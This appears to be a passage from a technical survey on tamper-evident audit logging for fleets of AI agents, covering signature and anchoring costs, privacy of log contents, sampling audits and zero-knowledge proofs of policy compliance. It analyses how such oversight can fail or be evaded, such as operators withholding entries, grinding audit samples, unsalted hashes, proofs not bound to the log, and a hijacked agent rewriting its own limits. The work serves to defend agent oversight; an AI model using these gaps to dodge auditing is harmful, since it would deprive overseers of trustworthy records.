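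### Signing each event or each batch

A signature over a Merkle root covers every event in the tree, so the signing time is spread across many events. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) measured this in a system that records the state of ordinary cloud services for agents to read. The system does not log the agents' own actions, but the signing works in the same way. One Ed25519 signature took 42.6 µs and covered 256 records, or 0.166 µs per record. Encoding and hashing brought the total to 0.266 µs per record. The Python prototypes took far longer, partly because this system is written in Rust and its records average only 18 bytes.

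The signature and batch header add about half a byte per record. Every 1,024 records, the system also saves a signed note of the latest sequence number and root in separate storage. This adds another 0.14 bytes per record and lets a verifier detect that the end of the log is missing, which ATI's log does not. In 500 trials, He and Yu tampered with stored records, sometimes by cutting off the end, and the checks detected the tampering every time.

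At the same speed, signing each of the fleet's events would take 43 seconds of processor time and 64 megabytes of storage a day. Signing them in batches of 256 would take 0.17 seconds and 250 kilobytes a day. Both are practical with Ed25519, so the choice between them depends on factors other than processor time and storage.

An event has no signature until its batch closes. The fleet fills a batch of 256 in about 22 seconds, but a single agent that makes one call a minute would need more than four hours, so batches need a time limit as well as a size limit. A crash can also lose the open batch unless the recorder has saved it to durable storage. Proving one event to an auditor takes an inclusion proof of eight hashes, or 256 bytes, in addition to the signature. Batches are the better default for an operator's own log, but signing each call is simpler where a service has to hand over a self-contained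 receipt for each one, as in Sello. An auditor who distrusts the operator needs anchors, because more frequent signatures don't help.

### What an anchor costs

Blockchains such as Ethereum charge for computation in units called gas. Bindschaedler and colleagues sent 100 anchors to a test network and measured an average of 91,800 gas each. They then calculated

fee per anchor = gas used × price of gas × price of ether

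with ether at $2,500. For Ethereum they assumed a gas price of 30 gwei, a gwei being a billionth of an ether, which gives $6.89 per anchor. For a secondary chain, which processes transactions itself and settles them on Ethereum in bulk, they assumed 0.01 gwei, which gives about a quarter of a cent. With one anchor per hundred events, 100,000 events cost $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on the secondary chain.

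Only the amount of gas used was measured. The 3,000-fold cost difference between the two chains is the ratio of their assumed gas prices. The $2.30 projection is probably too low because it leaves out the additional fee that secondary chains commonly charge for posting their data to Ethereum. Anyone budgeting for anchors would need to put current prices into the formula.

The fee is the same however many events the root covers. A fleet that combines all its events in one tree can therefore anchor at fixed intervals. Longer intervals cost less but leave recent events open to rewriting for longer. At the same assumed prices, six months of anchors would cost the following.

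| One anchor every | Anchors a day | Secondary chain | Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 events (about 9 seconds) | 10,000 | $4,200 | $12.6 million |
| Minute | 1,440 | $605 | $1.8 million |
| Hour | 24 | $10 | $30,200 |
| Day | 1 | $0.42 | $1,260 |

Anchoring every hundred events on Ethereum makes no sense for a fleet this size. An hour's exposure between anchors may be acceptable for invoice payments. Anchoring every minute on a secondary chain is still cheap, even if the true fee is several times the projection.

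A timestamping authority or transparency log might add less overhead, but measurements are lacking. *Mandato*, which relies on timestamps, presents a plan to measure its overhead and the resources needed for verification but reports no results yet.

### The fleet's bill

The figures above translate into the following processor time for the fleet, if each system ran at its measured speed on one core.

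| System | Protection | Writing one day's events | Checking six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Yu | One signature per 256 records | 0.3 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Nakrani | Hash chain | 22 seconds | 37 minutes |
| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | Hash chain, signature on each entry | 24 seconds | – |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Chain, Merkle batches, anchors | 6 minutes | – |
| Figuera | Signature and encryption on each receipt | 7.5 minutes | 16 hours |
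| Zhang | Merkle tree in a database | 21 minutes | – |

He and Yu's row is a lower bound, since agents' event records are much larger than theirs and take longer to hash. Zhang's row includes time spent waiting for storage but leaves out the slowdown in long logs. Even so, the slowest writer in the table keeps one core busy for less than half an hour a day. Checking six months of Sello receipts is the only job that takes hours, and the owner can split it across many cores because no receipt depends on another.

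At a million calls a day, event records of 512 bytes come to 512 megabytes a day and 94 gigabytes over six months, compared with 50 gigabytes for the plain log. Amazon charges $0.50 per gigabyte to take in log data, according to He and Yu. At that rate, the six months of data would cost $47 for the event records and $25 for the plain log, before any monthly storage fee.

Agents' payloads, such as tool results, are often much longer than the eighty or so words that fit in 512 bytes. Good figures for their size are scarce, but He and Yu's experiments permit a rough estimate. A model diagnosing faults in a cloud service from ordinary structured logs used 34,180 tokens and made 7.1 tool requests per incident, or about 4,800 tokens per request. At around four characters per token, that is close to 20 kilobytes. When the same model received its data in a much more compact form, the figure fell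 to about 6 kilobytes.

| What the fleet keeps | Per day | Six months | Charge at $0.50 per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 0.27 GB | 50 GB | $25 |
| Verifiable event records | 0.51 GB | 94 GB | $47 |
| Payloads of 6 kilobytes | 6 GB | 1.1 TB | $550 |
| Payloads of 20 kilobytes | 20 GB | 3.7 TB | $1,830 |

Payloads thus need an estimated 12 to 40 times as much storage as event records. The estimate covers one kind of task, and agents that handle screenshots or long documents would need more. An operator might pay less by keeping payloads in bulk storage instead of a log service. An operator that wants to know what its agents did has to keep the payloads anyway, so most of this cost isn't due to making the logs verifiable.

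How the operator stores them can matter more than their size. Models usually receive the whole conversation again at every step. If each of *n* steps adds *b* bytes and the recorder saves every request in full, it stores

b + 2b + … + nb = b × n(n + 1)/2

instead of *nb*. For a run of 50 steps, that is 25 times as much, and the fleet's 3.7 terabytes would become more than 90. A recorder can avoid this by storing each piece of text once and referring to it by its hash, which the event record contains already. Compression helps too. In He and Yu's tests, a standard compressor cut structured log records from 512 bytes to 113. But the recorder has to compress payloads before it encrypts them, because encrypted data does not shrink.

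### Signatures for records that must last

A signature on an agent's log has to remain secure for as long as somebody might dispute the record, which can be years, whereas most signatures on the web need to last only the seconds it takes to set up a connection. Suppose the bank signs a receipt with Ed25519 in 2026 and someone breaks the scheme in 2029. An operator could then forge a receipt from the bank and date it 2026, and an auditor couldn't tell it from a real one by the signature alone. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 make this a realistic concern.

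NIST's main post-quantum signature standard is ML-DSA. Its signatures are far longer than those of Ed25519, which uses 32-byte keys and 64-byte signatures, as in the receipts of *Epistemic Guard* (2026), a supervision system for agents that use tools. The smallest version of ML-DSA has a public key of 1,312 bytes and a signature of 2,420 bytes, 38 times as long. The hash-based SLH-DSA needs at least 7,856 bytes for a signature. Over six months, the fleet would need this much space for signatures alone:

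| Scheme | Signature | One per event | One per 256 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 64 bytes | 12 GB | 46 MB |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | 443 GB | 1.7 GB |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 bytes | 606 GB | 2.4 GB |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 bytes | 1,438 GB | 5.6 GB |

ML-DSA signatures take almost five times as much space as the event records if the operator signs each event, but less than three percent as much if it signs batches, even at the higher security level. This saving is the strongest argument for signing batches, and it makes SLH-DSA practical as well.

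Sello cannot easily use batches, since each service signs a receipt for a particular owner. Anyone can also copy its encrypted receipts from a public log today and decrypt them later if the elliptic-curve method protecting them is broken. The owner can add a new signature to an old record, but cannot recall the copies. Replacing both the signature and the key exchange with the post-quantum standards ML-DSA-44 and ML-KEM-768 would enlarge a receipt from 467 bytes to about 3.9 kilobytes, and the fleet's six-month total from 85 gigabytes to 710.

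Old logs are easier to protect. An operator can have the latest root of each log signed or timestamped under a new scheme, and that one signature or timestamp covers every record beneath the root. This has to happen while the old scheme is still secure, because afterwards nobody can be sure the records are the original ones.

Newer signature schemes can prove insecure. Rainbow's signatures were much shorter than ML-DSA's, which would make it attractive for logs, and it had reached the final round of NIST's post-quantum competition. Then Ward Beullens's *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (2022) presented an attack that recovers a private key at the smallest parameter setting in about that time, and NIST did not standardise Rainbow. It is safer to use a finished standard and make it replaceable. The header of each Sello receipt identifies the signature algorithm and key, so a verifier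 can tell how to check old records after the service changes schemes.

### Many writers, keys and staff

A hash chain can add only one record at a time, because each record needs the hash of the one before. The Flight Recorder and PunkGo both send all events through a single writer. In the Flight Recorder's synthetic workload, about 15% of the calls ran at the same time as others, but only in groups of two or three, so it did not test thousands of agents starting work at once. ATI claims only a small overhead per request, and its evaluation did not cover heavy load or thousands of agents either.

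He and Yu's test comes closest to production load. Their collector, the program that receives and stores signed batches, took in 284,000 records a second per core, including network handling and storage. That is over 20,000 times the fleet's average rate, though the records were very short. An operator could also give each agent its own chain and combine the chains' latest hashes in a Merkle tree. This removes the queue, but the auditor then needs a reliable list of chains, because the operator might leave a whole agent out of the tree.

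In most of these tests, the recorder runs on the same machine as the program it records. An auditor who distrusts the operator will want somebody else to run the recorder. If the agent then has to wait for an acknowledgement before it acts, every call includes a trip across a network. One extra millisecond is twenty times the Flight Recorder's median latency. The operator also has to decide whether agents stop work when the recorder is down. *Mandato* is designed to block calls in that case, which protects the log but stops the agents during every recorder outage.

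Signing benchmarks understate the work that keys require. In ATI, checking a caller's identity and certificate takes 151 µs, six times as long as writing the log entry. ATI's evaluation mentions protected hardware as a possible defence against theft of the signing key but does not test it. Communicating with such a device would add delay, which would be another reason to sign entries in batches. Sello needs a trustworthy list of every service's public key, and Figuera currently uses a signed file as a stopgap. If the owner loses the private decryption key, all past receipts become unreadable.

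Someone has to issue these keys, replace them, revoke stolen ones, test that backups still verify and investigate failed checks. None of the measurements include the cost of this work. With hourly anchors on a secondary chain, the fleet's event records and anchors cost less than $60 for six months, so one day of an engineer's time would cost more.

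## What logs reveal, and disclosing only selected entries

Payloads take up most of a log's storage and hold nearly all of its sensitive content, but the hashes and metadata in event records can also reveal a good deal. An operator can limit the exposure by disclosing only selected entries or fields to an auditor. This works well for answering questions about particular events, but much less well for showing that no violation occurred.

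### A second copy of sensitive data

When the invoice agent looks up a supplier's bank details, the recorder copies them into the log. The accounting system's access rules and deletion schedule don't automatically apply to that copy. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, warn that a complete log may hold the task, personal data and the contents of access tokens, which makes it a valuable target.

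*Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) searched the logs of 45 real coding-agent sessions for secrets such as passwords and access tokens. It found strings that looked like credentials in 1,326 of 102,233 records, across 16 sessions. Some may be false positives, since the search matched patterns. But 208 of the matches were identified with high confidence as access tokens. These matches contained only five different tokens, each appearing about 40 times on average.

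An operator can avoid this by leaving the content out. Khan and K S's ledger keeps only approved fields for each type of event, which excludes prompts, commands and tool outputs. It also replaces anything that looks like a credential. The ledger takes up a fifth of the space of the raw logs, and the same search found no credentials in it. The coding tools' own transcripts remain in place and still contain the secrets.

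A log without content is also much less useful to an auditor. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct the action. According to Zhao, a claim that an agent follows a policy is undecidable if the log lacks a field that the policy depends on. An operator that wants to prove anything about amounts or recipients therefore has to store that data and control who can read it.

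### Guessing what a hash hides

The search that recovers an invoice amount from its bare hash also works on phone numbers. Suppose the agent sends a supplier a text message, and the event record stores the SHA-256 hash of the supplier's ten-digit number. Trying all 10¹⁰ possible numbers takes about 17 minutes at ten million hashes a second, a plausible speed for one processor core. If the results are saved in a table, the same table can be used to look up every other phone number in the log.

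The random number that prevents this search is called a salt. The recorder draws a fresh 128-bit salt s for each phone number, stores

H(s ‖ number)

in the event record, and keeps s with the encrypted payload. An attacker now has to guess s as well. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible salts, so testing a single phone number against all of them would take around 10¹⁹ years at a trillion hashes a second. Fresh salts also hide repetition. Without them, two messages to the same supplier leave identical hashes, which anyone can notice without guessing.

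*ClaimReceipt* (2026), a system of receipts for evaluations of agents, uses a more careful version of the same idea:

commitment = HMAC(n, tag ‖ length of x ‖ x)

Here n is a fresh secret 32-byte value and x is the private data. The tag identifies the kind of data and the length marks where it ends, so nobody can present one kind of value as another.

Several recorders designed for agents don't appear to take this precaution. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, keeps plain SHA-256 hashes of each interaction's input and output and counts this as preserving privacy. *Mandato*'s design has hash commitments to sensitive arguments, but its description mentions no salt. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't mention one either, and conclude that an auditor without the decryption key learns nothing about an event's content. That is true only if the payload is hard to guess. A long document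 or a random identifier in the payload makes guessing infeasible, but a manager's response to an approval request may have only two plausible values.

Splitting data into small pieces before hashing makes it easier to guess the contents from the hashes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) considers a device that hashes the network traffic of an AI data centre. If each message carries one token of a model's output in a fixed template, a table of 200,000 hashes, one for each possible token, is enough to recover the token.

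Inclusion proofs can expose a neighbouring record in the same way. The proof for event 5 contains L6, the hash of record 6. An auditor who has opened record 5 already knows the link that record 6 contains, and can narrow down record 6's time and tool. If that record's payload hash has no salt, the auditor may be able to guess the rest and check the guess against L6. Salting every payload hash protects both records.

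### What metadata gives away

The Flight Recorder leaves the tool's name, the time and the recorder's identity unencrypted in each event record. From the invoice agent's records, a reader could count the firm's payments, see when it pays and notice a month in which payments stopped. *aiAuthZ* adds the reason for every decision to its chain, and a reason such as "path_denied:/etc/passwd" includes the file the agent tried to open. Only the owner can read the content of Figuera's receipts, but anyone who holds the agent's authorisation token can find and count them.

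Hiding all metadata would make the log hard to search and deprive an automatic policy check of the data it needs. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal, 2026) proposes deciding field by field what to disclose. A program beside the agent first hashes the full arguments of a call, then passes some fields to the policy engine unchanged, reduces others to a less revealing form and drops the rest. The policy engine bases its decision on the fields it receives, and the ledger stores those fields with the hash. In Oswal's reference set of 19 fields from five types of action, 11 pass unchanged, six are reduced and two, an email's subject and a payment's memo, are dropped.

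| Original value | What passes on | What it still reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Email recipient | Domain | The organisations the firm deals with |
| Payee | Whether the payee is on the approved list | One yes-or-no fact |
| Web address of an outside service | Host name and general form of the path | Which service, and often for what purpose |
| File path | Folder, with identifiers masked | The kind of record, such as a patient's |

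The payee rule is the best of these because the policy needs only a yes or no. The host name is harder to deal with because a call to a specialist medical service reveals something about the person concerned even if the log doesn't name them. Oswal offers no remedy for this.

An early version of the file rule masked any part of a path that looked like an identifier. It left "patient-record-778812" untouched, because the number was attached to words. Oswal fixed this by dropping the whole file name, so a policy can no longer distinguish between files in the same folder. Removing whole components is a good general rule, because the program doesn't have to recognise every format a name or number might take.

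The program hashes the arguments before reducing them, so an operator can later change which fields it passes on without invalidating old entries. An auditor who is given the arguments can hash them to confirm that they are genuine. But Oswal's hash has no salt, so anyone else with a copy of the ledger can test guesses the same way. The ledger also stores the exact length of the arguments, which helps them rule out wrong guesses. Adding a salt would fix this without changing the rest of the design.

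### One key per event

The Flight Recorder derives its per-event encryption keys with HKDF, a standard function that turns one secret into many keys. For event i in batch t, it computes

K(t) = HKDF(master secret, t)

k(t, i) = HKDF(K(t), i)

and encrypts the payload with k(t, i). With that key from the operator, the auditor decrypts the payload, hashes it, compares the result with the payload hash in the event record, and checks the record's inclusion proof. The operator cannot substitute another payload, because its hash would differ. The auditor cannot derive other keys from this one, because HKDF doesn't run backwards.

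Key derivation runs forwards, so anyone with K(t) can open the whole batch, which held 100 events in most of the tests. Anyone with the master secret can open every batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore claim selective disclosure only for audits in which the operator cooperates and the auditor accepts the individual keys.

Oswal objects to encrypted ledgers because the organisation under audit normally holds the key, so the party with most reason to misuse the data can still read it. This matters most when the agent acts for somebody else. The owner could hold the keys instead, as in Figuera's design, but would then have to take part in every audit.

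### Erasing a payload

Suppose the supplier's bookkeeper asks the firm to erase the email from event 7. Deleting the event's key doesn't erase the email, because the operator can derive the key again from the batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues point this out and say that the operator has to destroy or replace the batch-key material. By their formula, even that is insufficient, because the operator can regenerate the batch key from the master secret. Destroying the master secret would work, but it would also make every other payload unrecoverable.

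The remedy is to give each event an independent random key, store the keys in a separate protected table, and delete the key for event 7. At 32 bytes each, the fleet's keys for six months take up 5.9 gigabytes, while the payloads take up terabytes.

*aiAuthZ* removes the encrypted payloads instead, and adds an entry to the chain recording the removal. It calls this crypto-erasure, although that term usually means destroying a key so that every copy of the encrypted data becomes unreadable. The gateway encrypts all payloads under one master key and keeps that key, so a backup made before the erasure would still be readable.

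| What the operator destroys | What it can still recover the payload from |
|---|---|
| The derived key for one event | The batch key |
| The batch key | The master secret |
| The master secret | Nothing, but all other payloads are lost too |
| A random key used for one event | A backup of the key table |
| The encrypted payload | A backup of the payload, with its key |

The hash stays in the log in every case, because the chain depends on it. *aiAuthZ* hashes messages with plain SHA-256, so somebody could still recover a short, predictable message by guessing after the payload is deleted. If the recorder used a salt and the operator deletes the salt along with the payload, nobody can test guesses against the remaining hash, and the chain still verifies.

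No cryptographic check can show that the operator kept no other copy. Bindschaedler and colleagues also leave open whether this kind of erasure satisfies data-protection law.

### Revealing one field

An auditor who wants to know only the amount of a payment doesn't need the rest of the payload. SD-JWT is an internet standard for revealing single fields of a signed record, set out by Fett, Yasuda and Campbell (2025), in *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*. They designed it for credentials such as digital identity documents, but it would suit a payment record from a bank willing to issue one:

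1. For each field, the bank writes down a fresh salt, the field's name and its value, for example ["k9Tz…", "amount", "4800.00"].
2. It hashes each of these items, puts the hashes into the record in shuffled order, and signs the record.
3. It gives the operator the signed record and all the items.
4. To reveal the amount, the operator sends the auditor the record and that one item.
5. The auditor checks the bank's signature, hashes the item and looks for the result in the record.

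The auditor learns the amount but nothing about the payee. Because the bank signed the record, the auditor doesn't have to trust the operator about the amount.

Fett and colleagues also allow decoy hashes, which hide how many fields a record has. Decoys are useful in identity documents but harmful in an audit log. If the invoice agent's record has no approval field, a decoy makes it look as though the operator is withholding one. A log should use a fixed list of fields, each in a visible position, so that an auditor can ask for the approval and treat a failure to produce it as a finding.

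The salted hashes take very little computing time. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Signing and Verification Performance of Verifiable Credential Formats*, Fujie and Suzuki (2026) timed the whole process of issuing a credential, revealing five of its 20 fields and verifying the result. On a cloud server, this took 0.298 ms with SD-JWT and 0.265 ms with mdoc, the format used for mobile driving licences, which also relies on salted hashes. The gap between the two varied between machines.

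BBS+ signatures hide more than SD-JWT but take longer. The issuer signs a list of fields with a single signature. The holder then produces a zero-knowledge proof that it has a valid signature on a list containing the revealed values, without showing the signature or the other values. Each proof looks unrelated to the others, so two auditors cannot tell from the proofs alone that they saw the same credential. They can tell with SD-JWT, because the signature and hashes are the same every time.

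Zhou uses BBS+ for certificates that state which model an agent runs and which tools it may use. The agent can prove to another firm that it has a particular permission without disclosing its other tools or its model version.

| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| Check one Ed25519 signature (Zhou) | 0.032 ms |
| Check an agent's certificate chain (Zhou) | 0.097 ms |
| SD-JWT: issue, reveal 5 of 20 fields, verify (Fujie and Suzuki) | 0.298 ms |
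| BBS+: prove 6 of 16 fields (Zhou) | 14.66 ms |
| BBS+: verify that proof (Zhou) | 13.80 ms |

Zhou reports that verifying BBS+ takes 142 times as long as verifying a chain of several signatures. Compared with a single signature, it takes more than 400 times as long. For a million disclosures a day, BBS+ would need about four hours of processor time to prove and nearly as long to verify, compared with five minutes for SD-JWT. Audits usually involve far fewer disclosures, so either method is practical.

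Salted hashes are still the better choice for logs. An auditor has to know which entry a field came from, and the inclusion proof identifies that entry, so the main advantage of BBS+ is lost. BBS+ makes more sense for credentials that an agent shows to many counterparties. According to *Self-Sovereign Identity and eIDAS 2.0* (2026), the BBS standards were still drafts. BBS+ also depends on elliptic curves, whereas an operator can sign salted hashes with a post-quantum scheme.

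### Who chooses what to open

All these methods let the operator prove that what it reveals is genuine, but they don't make it reveal everything relevant. For invoice 2217, the operator could reveal the payment and the bank's confirmation but withhold the manager's refusal in event 3. If the auditor has all eight event records, the visible metadata shows that the agent requested an approval, and the auditor can ask for that payload. An auditor given only the entries the operator picked would see no sign of event 3.

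Selective disclosure is therefore best suited to questions about specific events. Checking whether a manager approved a particular payment takes two openings and a few milliseconds. It is much harder to show that the agent never paid without approval, because any unopened payment might lack it. Opening every entry would settle the question for the payments in the log, but would also give up the confidentiality that selective disclosure is meant to protect.

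Random samples are a workable compromise, provided that the operator cannot predict them. The order of the steps is important:

1. The operator anchors the root and the number of entries.
2. The auditor draws entries at random.
3. The operator supplies the payload or the required fields for each one, with the salts and inclusion proofs.
4. The auditor tests each entry against the rule and counts any that the operator cannot produce as failures.

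Without the last step, an operator could claim to have lost the incriminating payloads. The auditor must also draw the sample after the anchor, and the selection must not depend only on the root. If 1% of payments break the rule, a sample of 459 has about a 1% chance of containing no violation. If that sample is calculated from the root, the operator could change a salt in the last record, recompute the root and check the new sample, and would probably find one with no violations after about a hundred attempts. The auditor can prevent this by choosing the entries privately or by using a public random number published after the anchor.

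The arithmetic is simple. If a share p of payments break the rule, the chance that n randomly chosen ones all comply is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose all n do comply. The auditor can then reject any value of p that would have made this outcome less likely than some small threshold α, which leaves

p ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

Zhou derives this bound to test whether an agent has secretly switched models, but it applies to any series of independent pass-or-fail checks. With α at 1%, finding no violations in 50 payments gives an upper bound of 8.8% on the share of payments that break the rule, and finding none in 459 lowers that bound to 1%.

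In the invoice example one call in eight was a payment. If the same is true of the whole fleet, its six-month log contains about 22.9 million payments. To have a good chance of finding at least one violation, the auditor would have to open this many:

| Payments that break the rule | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (229,000) | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 (22,900) | 2,995 | 4,603 |
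| 1 in 10,000 (2,290) | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| A single payment | 21.7 million | 22.6 million |

The sample size barely depends on the size of the log unless violations are extremely rare. Opening 459 payments of 20 kilobytes each means sending the auditor around 10 megabytes. If the fields in each record are salted separately, the auditor needs to see only the amounts and approvals for those 459 payments. Sampling is a strong check for faults that affect many payments, such as a switched-off approval step.

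An auditor who samples only payments relies on the tool names in the event records to identify them. An operator could label a payment as a database query, so the auditor should open some of the other entries too. Visible metadata can also make sampling more efficient. If each record shows whether a payment was above a certain size, the auditor can open all the large ones and sample the rest.

Even if a clean sample indicates that at most 1% of 22.9 million payments were unapproved, that could still be 229,000 payments. Sampling is also very unlikely to catch a single breach of a rule that the agent must never break, such as a cap on payments. The auditor could check the cap for every payment in the log by asking for all the amount fields, but that would disclose everything the firm paid. Zero-knowledge proofs over the hidden entries are meant to give the same answer without revealing any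 of them.

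## Zero-knowledge proofs that logged values obey a rule

Proving that one hidden payment stays under a cap takes about 12 milliseconds on one processor core, and checking the proof takes about two. Proving the same for every payment in a log takes far more computation, mainly because the prover has to recompute the log's hashes inside the proof. Whether the fleet can feasibly produce a daily proof therefore depends heavily on the hash function, which the operator has to choose before the agents write their first entry.

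### An order and its limit

Gopalakrishna describes a trading agent that wants to place an order for a retail client. A separate risk agent must check that the order doesn't exceed the client's $10 million limit, but it doesn't need to know the amount.

A program beside the trading agent commits to the amount v, using a random number r:

C = vG + rH

Here G and H are fixed points on an elliptic curve, and nobody knows how to express one as a multiple of the other. Every possible amount fits C for some value of r, so C alone reveals nothing. This is called a Pedersen commitment, and unlike a salted hash it allows arithmetic on the hidden value. The risk agent's side knows the cap and can compute

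D = cap · G − C = (cap − v)G − rH

which is a commitment to cap − v, the unused part of the limit. The prover then proves two range statements:

0 ≤ v < 2³² and 0 ≤ cap − v < 2³²

An order of $7.35 million leaves 265 million cents under the cap, which is within the range. An order of $12.5 million would leave minus 250 million cents. Arithmetic on the curve wraps around like the hours on a clock, so minus 250 million becomes a 76-digit number, far outside the range. Negative orders would also fit under the cap, but the statement about v itself excludes them.

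A prover can show that a committed number lies in a range by committing to each of its binary digits separately, proving that every digit is 0 or 1, and showing that the digits together represent the committed number. Gopalakrishna built a simple version of this and compared it with Bulletproofs, which compresses the proof to 32(9 + 2 log₂ n) bytes for n binary digits.

| What the proof covers | Prove | Verify | Size |
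|---|---|---|---|
| One 32-bit range, digit by digit | 749 ms | 766 ms | 28.3 KB |
| One 32-bit range, Bulletproofs | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms | 608 bytes |
| One 64-bit range, Bulletproofs | 11.5 ms | 1.8 ms | 672 bytes |
| Sixteen 64-bit ranges in one Bulletproof | 173 ms | 13.7 ms | 928 bytes |

Gopalakrishna's main figures for the rule are 6.2 ms to produce a proof, 1.0 ms to check it and 608 bytes for its size, but they cover only one of the two range statements the rule needs. Separate proofs of both would take 12.4 ms to produce and 2.0 ms to check, and would occupy 1,216 bytes. A joint proof would cover 64 bits, so it should take about as long as the 64-bit range proof in the table, and the formula gives the same size, 672 bytes. Gopalakrishna also timed the whole exchange with the slower method at 1,514 ms. That is almost exactly the time for one 32-bit proof and one verification, so that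 run may also have covered only one statement.

Doubling the proving time hardly matters for an agent that spends seconds on each model call. If one call in eight is a payment, the fleet makes 125,000 payments a day. Proving that each payment obeys the cap would take 24 minutes of processor time and 84 megabytes of storage, and an auditor could check all the proofs in under four minutes.

Eight payments require sixteen range proofs. Combining them into one proof cuts the total size from 10,752 bytes to 928 bytes and roughly halves the verification time. It saves the prover almost no time, since sixteen separate proofs would take 184 ms. If one of the eight payments exceeds the cap, the prover cannot produce the combined proof, and the auditor doesn't learn which payment exceeds it.

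Like Ed25519 signatures, Bulletproofs depend on elliptic curves. If someone breaks the curve, past amounts stay hidden because C is consistent with every possible amount. However, an operator who breaks it can prove false statements.

### The gateway around the proof

If a hijacked agent could write its own rule, it would set a higher cap. Gopalakrishna therefore keeps the rules in a registry, where the people responsible for policy sign each one. The gateway, a small program without a language model, checks the signature whenever it reads a rule and issues a fresh random number, or nonce, for every request. The prover binds the proof to the nonce, the order number, both agents' identities and the rule's version, so it fails for any other order or version.

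All eleven adversarial tests gave the expected result. The gateway rejected proofs with altered digits, proofs replayed under a different nonce or rule version, and rules without a valid signature from the policy team. A malicious prover tried 2,000 times to pass off a 2 as a binary digit and never succeeded. Gopalakrishna calls this last test a sanity check on the code, which is fair, because 2,000 random guesses would also fail against a much weaker scheme.

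Gopalakrishna also ran the system over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The receiving server rejected an order that had no proof and another that came with a valid proof for a different order. MCP has no field for such proofs, so Gopalakrishna had to add one.

The committed amount may still differ from the one in the system of record. To narrow this gap in source integrity, Gopalakrishna ties the proof to an enclave:

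1. The gateway issues a nonce.
2. A program inside the enclave reads the amount and commits to it.
3. The enclave produces a signed attestation that contains the program's measurement and a hash of the commitment, the rule, the nonce and the order number.
4. The prover mixes a hash of this attestation into the range proof.

The attestation is then valid only for this commitment, and the proof is valid only for this attestation, so nobody can combine a genuine attestation with a proof from elsewhere. The registry also lists which program may produce the statement, and the same signature covers both this entry and the cap.

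Gopalakrishna has tested this only against a mock attestation authority whose root key anyone can derive. The tests show that the steps work together but provide no evidence of security against someone who controls the machine. On real hardware, the attestation would be several kilobytes, much larger than the proof, and checking its certificates would add a delay that nobody has measured for this design.

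The mock did expose one mismatch between the prover and the gateway. An early version of the prover always attached an attestation, but the gateway expected one only if the registry listed a program, so every proof failed when the registry listed none. The failure appeared only when the whole system was run, not in the unit tests. An operator who introduces attestation gradually could block its own payments in the same way.

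### Connecting a proof to the log

An auditor can use a proof about a log only if the hidden values in the proof are the same values already fixed in the log. In several other systems for agents, this connection between proof and log is weak or missing.

Zhou wants to show that an agent ran the model it claims to run. A replay service runs the declared model again on the recorded input. The agent then proves, without revealing either text, that the characters of the new output match those of the original in at least a given share of positions. For 1,024 characters, the circuit has 19,238 constraints (equations the hidden values must satisfy). The proof takes 174 ms for 1,024 characters and 750 ms for 4,096. Verification takes 1.3 ms in either case.

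Zhou acknowledges that the proof does not show that the declared model produced the second text, so the auditor has to trust the replay service. The proof also doesn't connect the "original" text to the hash in the log, because the circuit, as Zhou specifies it, compares the texts without hashing them. A dishonest prover could therefore submit any text twice. Computing SHA-256 inside the proof takes roughly 30,000 constraints for every 64 bytes. For a text of 1,024 characters, that adds about half a million constraints and, at Zhou's speed, would increase the 174 ms to about five seconds.

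The comparison is also loose. When Zhou ran each model twice, the two outputs agreed in 98.7% of positions for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 16.9% for Kimi K2.5. The threshold that best separated one model from another was 14.6%, so a valid proof at that threshold would establish little similarity between the two texts.

*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) describes a prototype that proves an agent's plan satisfies a policy before the agent acts. The proof takes 352 ms to produce and 309 ms to verify. Both figures include the time to start the software, which probably accounts for nearly all of the verification time, since Zhou verified a proof of the same type in 1.3 ms. The verifier sees a SHA-256 hash of the plan, and the proof is supposed to show that the hashed plan satisfies the policy. But the circuit has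 only 531 constraints, far too few to compute SHA-256, so the prototype apparently hashes the plan outside the proof. In that case, a prover could pair the hash of one plan with a proof about another. Even if this were fixed, the agent could obtain permission for one request and carry out a different one, a limitation that Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández point out.

Jing and Qi (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents*, hash the messages inside the proof. After an MCP session, the agent proves how many messages of each of eight types it exchanged, and publishes a hash of every message. The hashes are unsalted, and the circuit accepts only messages of up to 64 bytes that contain a type and nothing else. An auditor can therefore hash all eight possible messages and match them to the published hashes, which reveals the order of the messages as well as the counts.

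Jing and Qi's privacy theorem fails for the same reason. Under the theorem, an attacker who picks two messages cannot tell which of them the agent used in a proof. But the attacker can find out by hashing both and comparing the results with the published hash. Adding a salt would fix both the theorem and the design.

The paper proposes proving how many tokens an agent used, for billing, but its circuit counts only message types. It reports an overhead of less than 4.14%, partly because the agent produces the proof after the session has ended. This is a sensible way to avoid delay, but the figure can't be used to estimate the overhead per message in real sessions, whose messages are much longer.

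In *The Aegis Protocol*, Adapala and Alugubelly (2025) simulated proving times instead of running a prover. They drew the times from a log-normal distribution whose median they had set to about 2.79 seconds, so their reported median of 2.79 seconds for a policy check repeats the assumption. In their example policy, an agent's clearance must be at least as high as the data's classification. Both values are public, so a verifier could compare them directly without a proof.

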